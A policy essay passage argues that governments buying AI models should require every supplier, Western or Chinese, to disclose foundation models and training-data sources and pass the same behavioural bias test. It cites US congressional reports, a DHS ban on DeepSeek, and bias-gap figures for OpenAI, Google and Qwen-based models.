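The Strategist report recommends that Australia and its democratic partners require companies to disclose their models' foundations and test them for Chinese political bias. It also recommends that governments encourage the use of Western foundations. It argues that the Communist Party's preferences could otherwise affect hiring and moderation. Disclosure can apply equally to everyone, but the proposed test looks for only one country's influence, and the preference for Western models assumes they have passed a test that nobody has required them to take.

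American lawmakers have broader concerns. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that recommends, among other things, building American alternatives and finding out which models companies run. The chairmen warn that a company adopting a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". A bank in Jakarta could raise the same concern about an American model. The committees single out China partly because its developers answer to Beijing, companies could come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and the models have hacking abilities. Most of these are security arguments. A government can restrict a supplier on security grounds without proving political bias, but it should then defend the restriction with security evidence. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek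 from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

Replacing a model can be slow for a business. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model. Airbnb uses a Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb would learn little about that assistant from a general score on Tiananmen questions, and more by checking whether it treats a complaint from a host in Taipei like one from a host in Shanghai or Chicago.

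A rule based on behaviour can give different results from one based on origin. Suppose a buyer accepted only decision models with a gap of at most 5 points on Hirundo's test. OpenAI's model would pass and Google's would narrowly fail. Of the 17 Qwen-based models, only Base Labs' joey-1, with a gap of 1.3 points, would pass before the update, but 12 would pass after it. A rule that favoured Western foundation models would accept Google's model and reject all 17 Qwen-based models.

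An equal purchasing rule would therefore require every supplier to disclose the foundation model and any models that generated its training data. Nemotron shows why the training data matters. Every supplier would also have to run matched tests for the intended use, with cases about the buyer's own country as well as its rivals, and meet the same limit on bias. An American agency could still give more weight to bias towards Beijing, but it would also have the figures for bias towards Washington.
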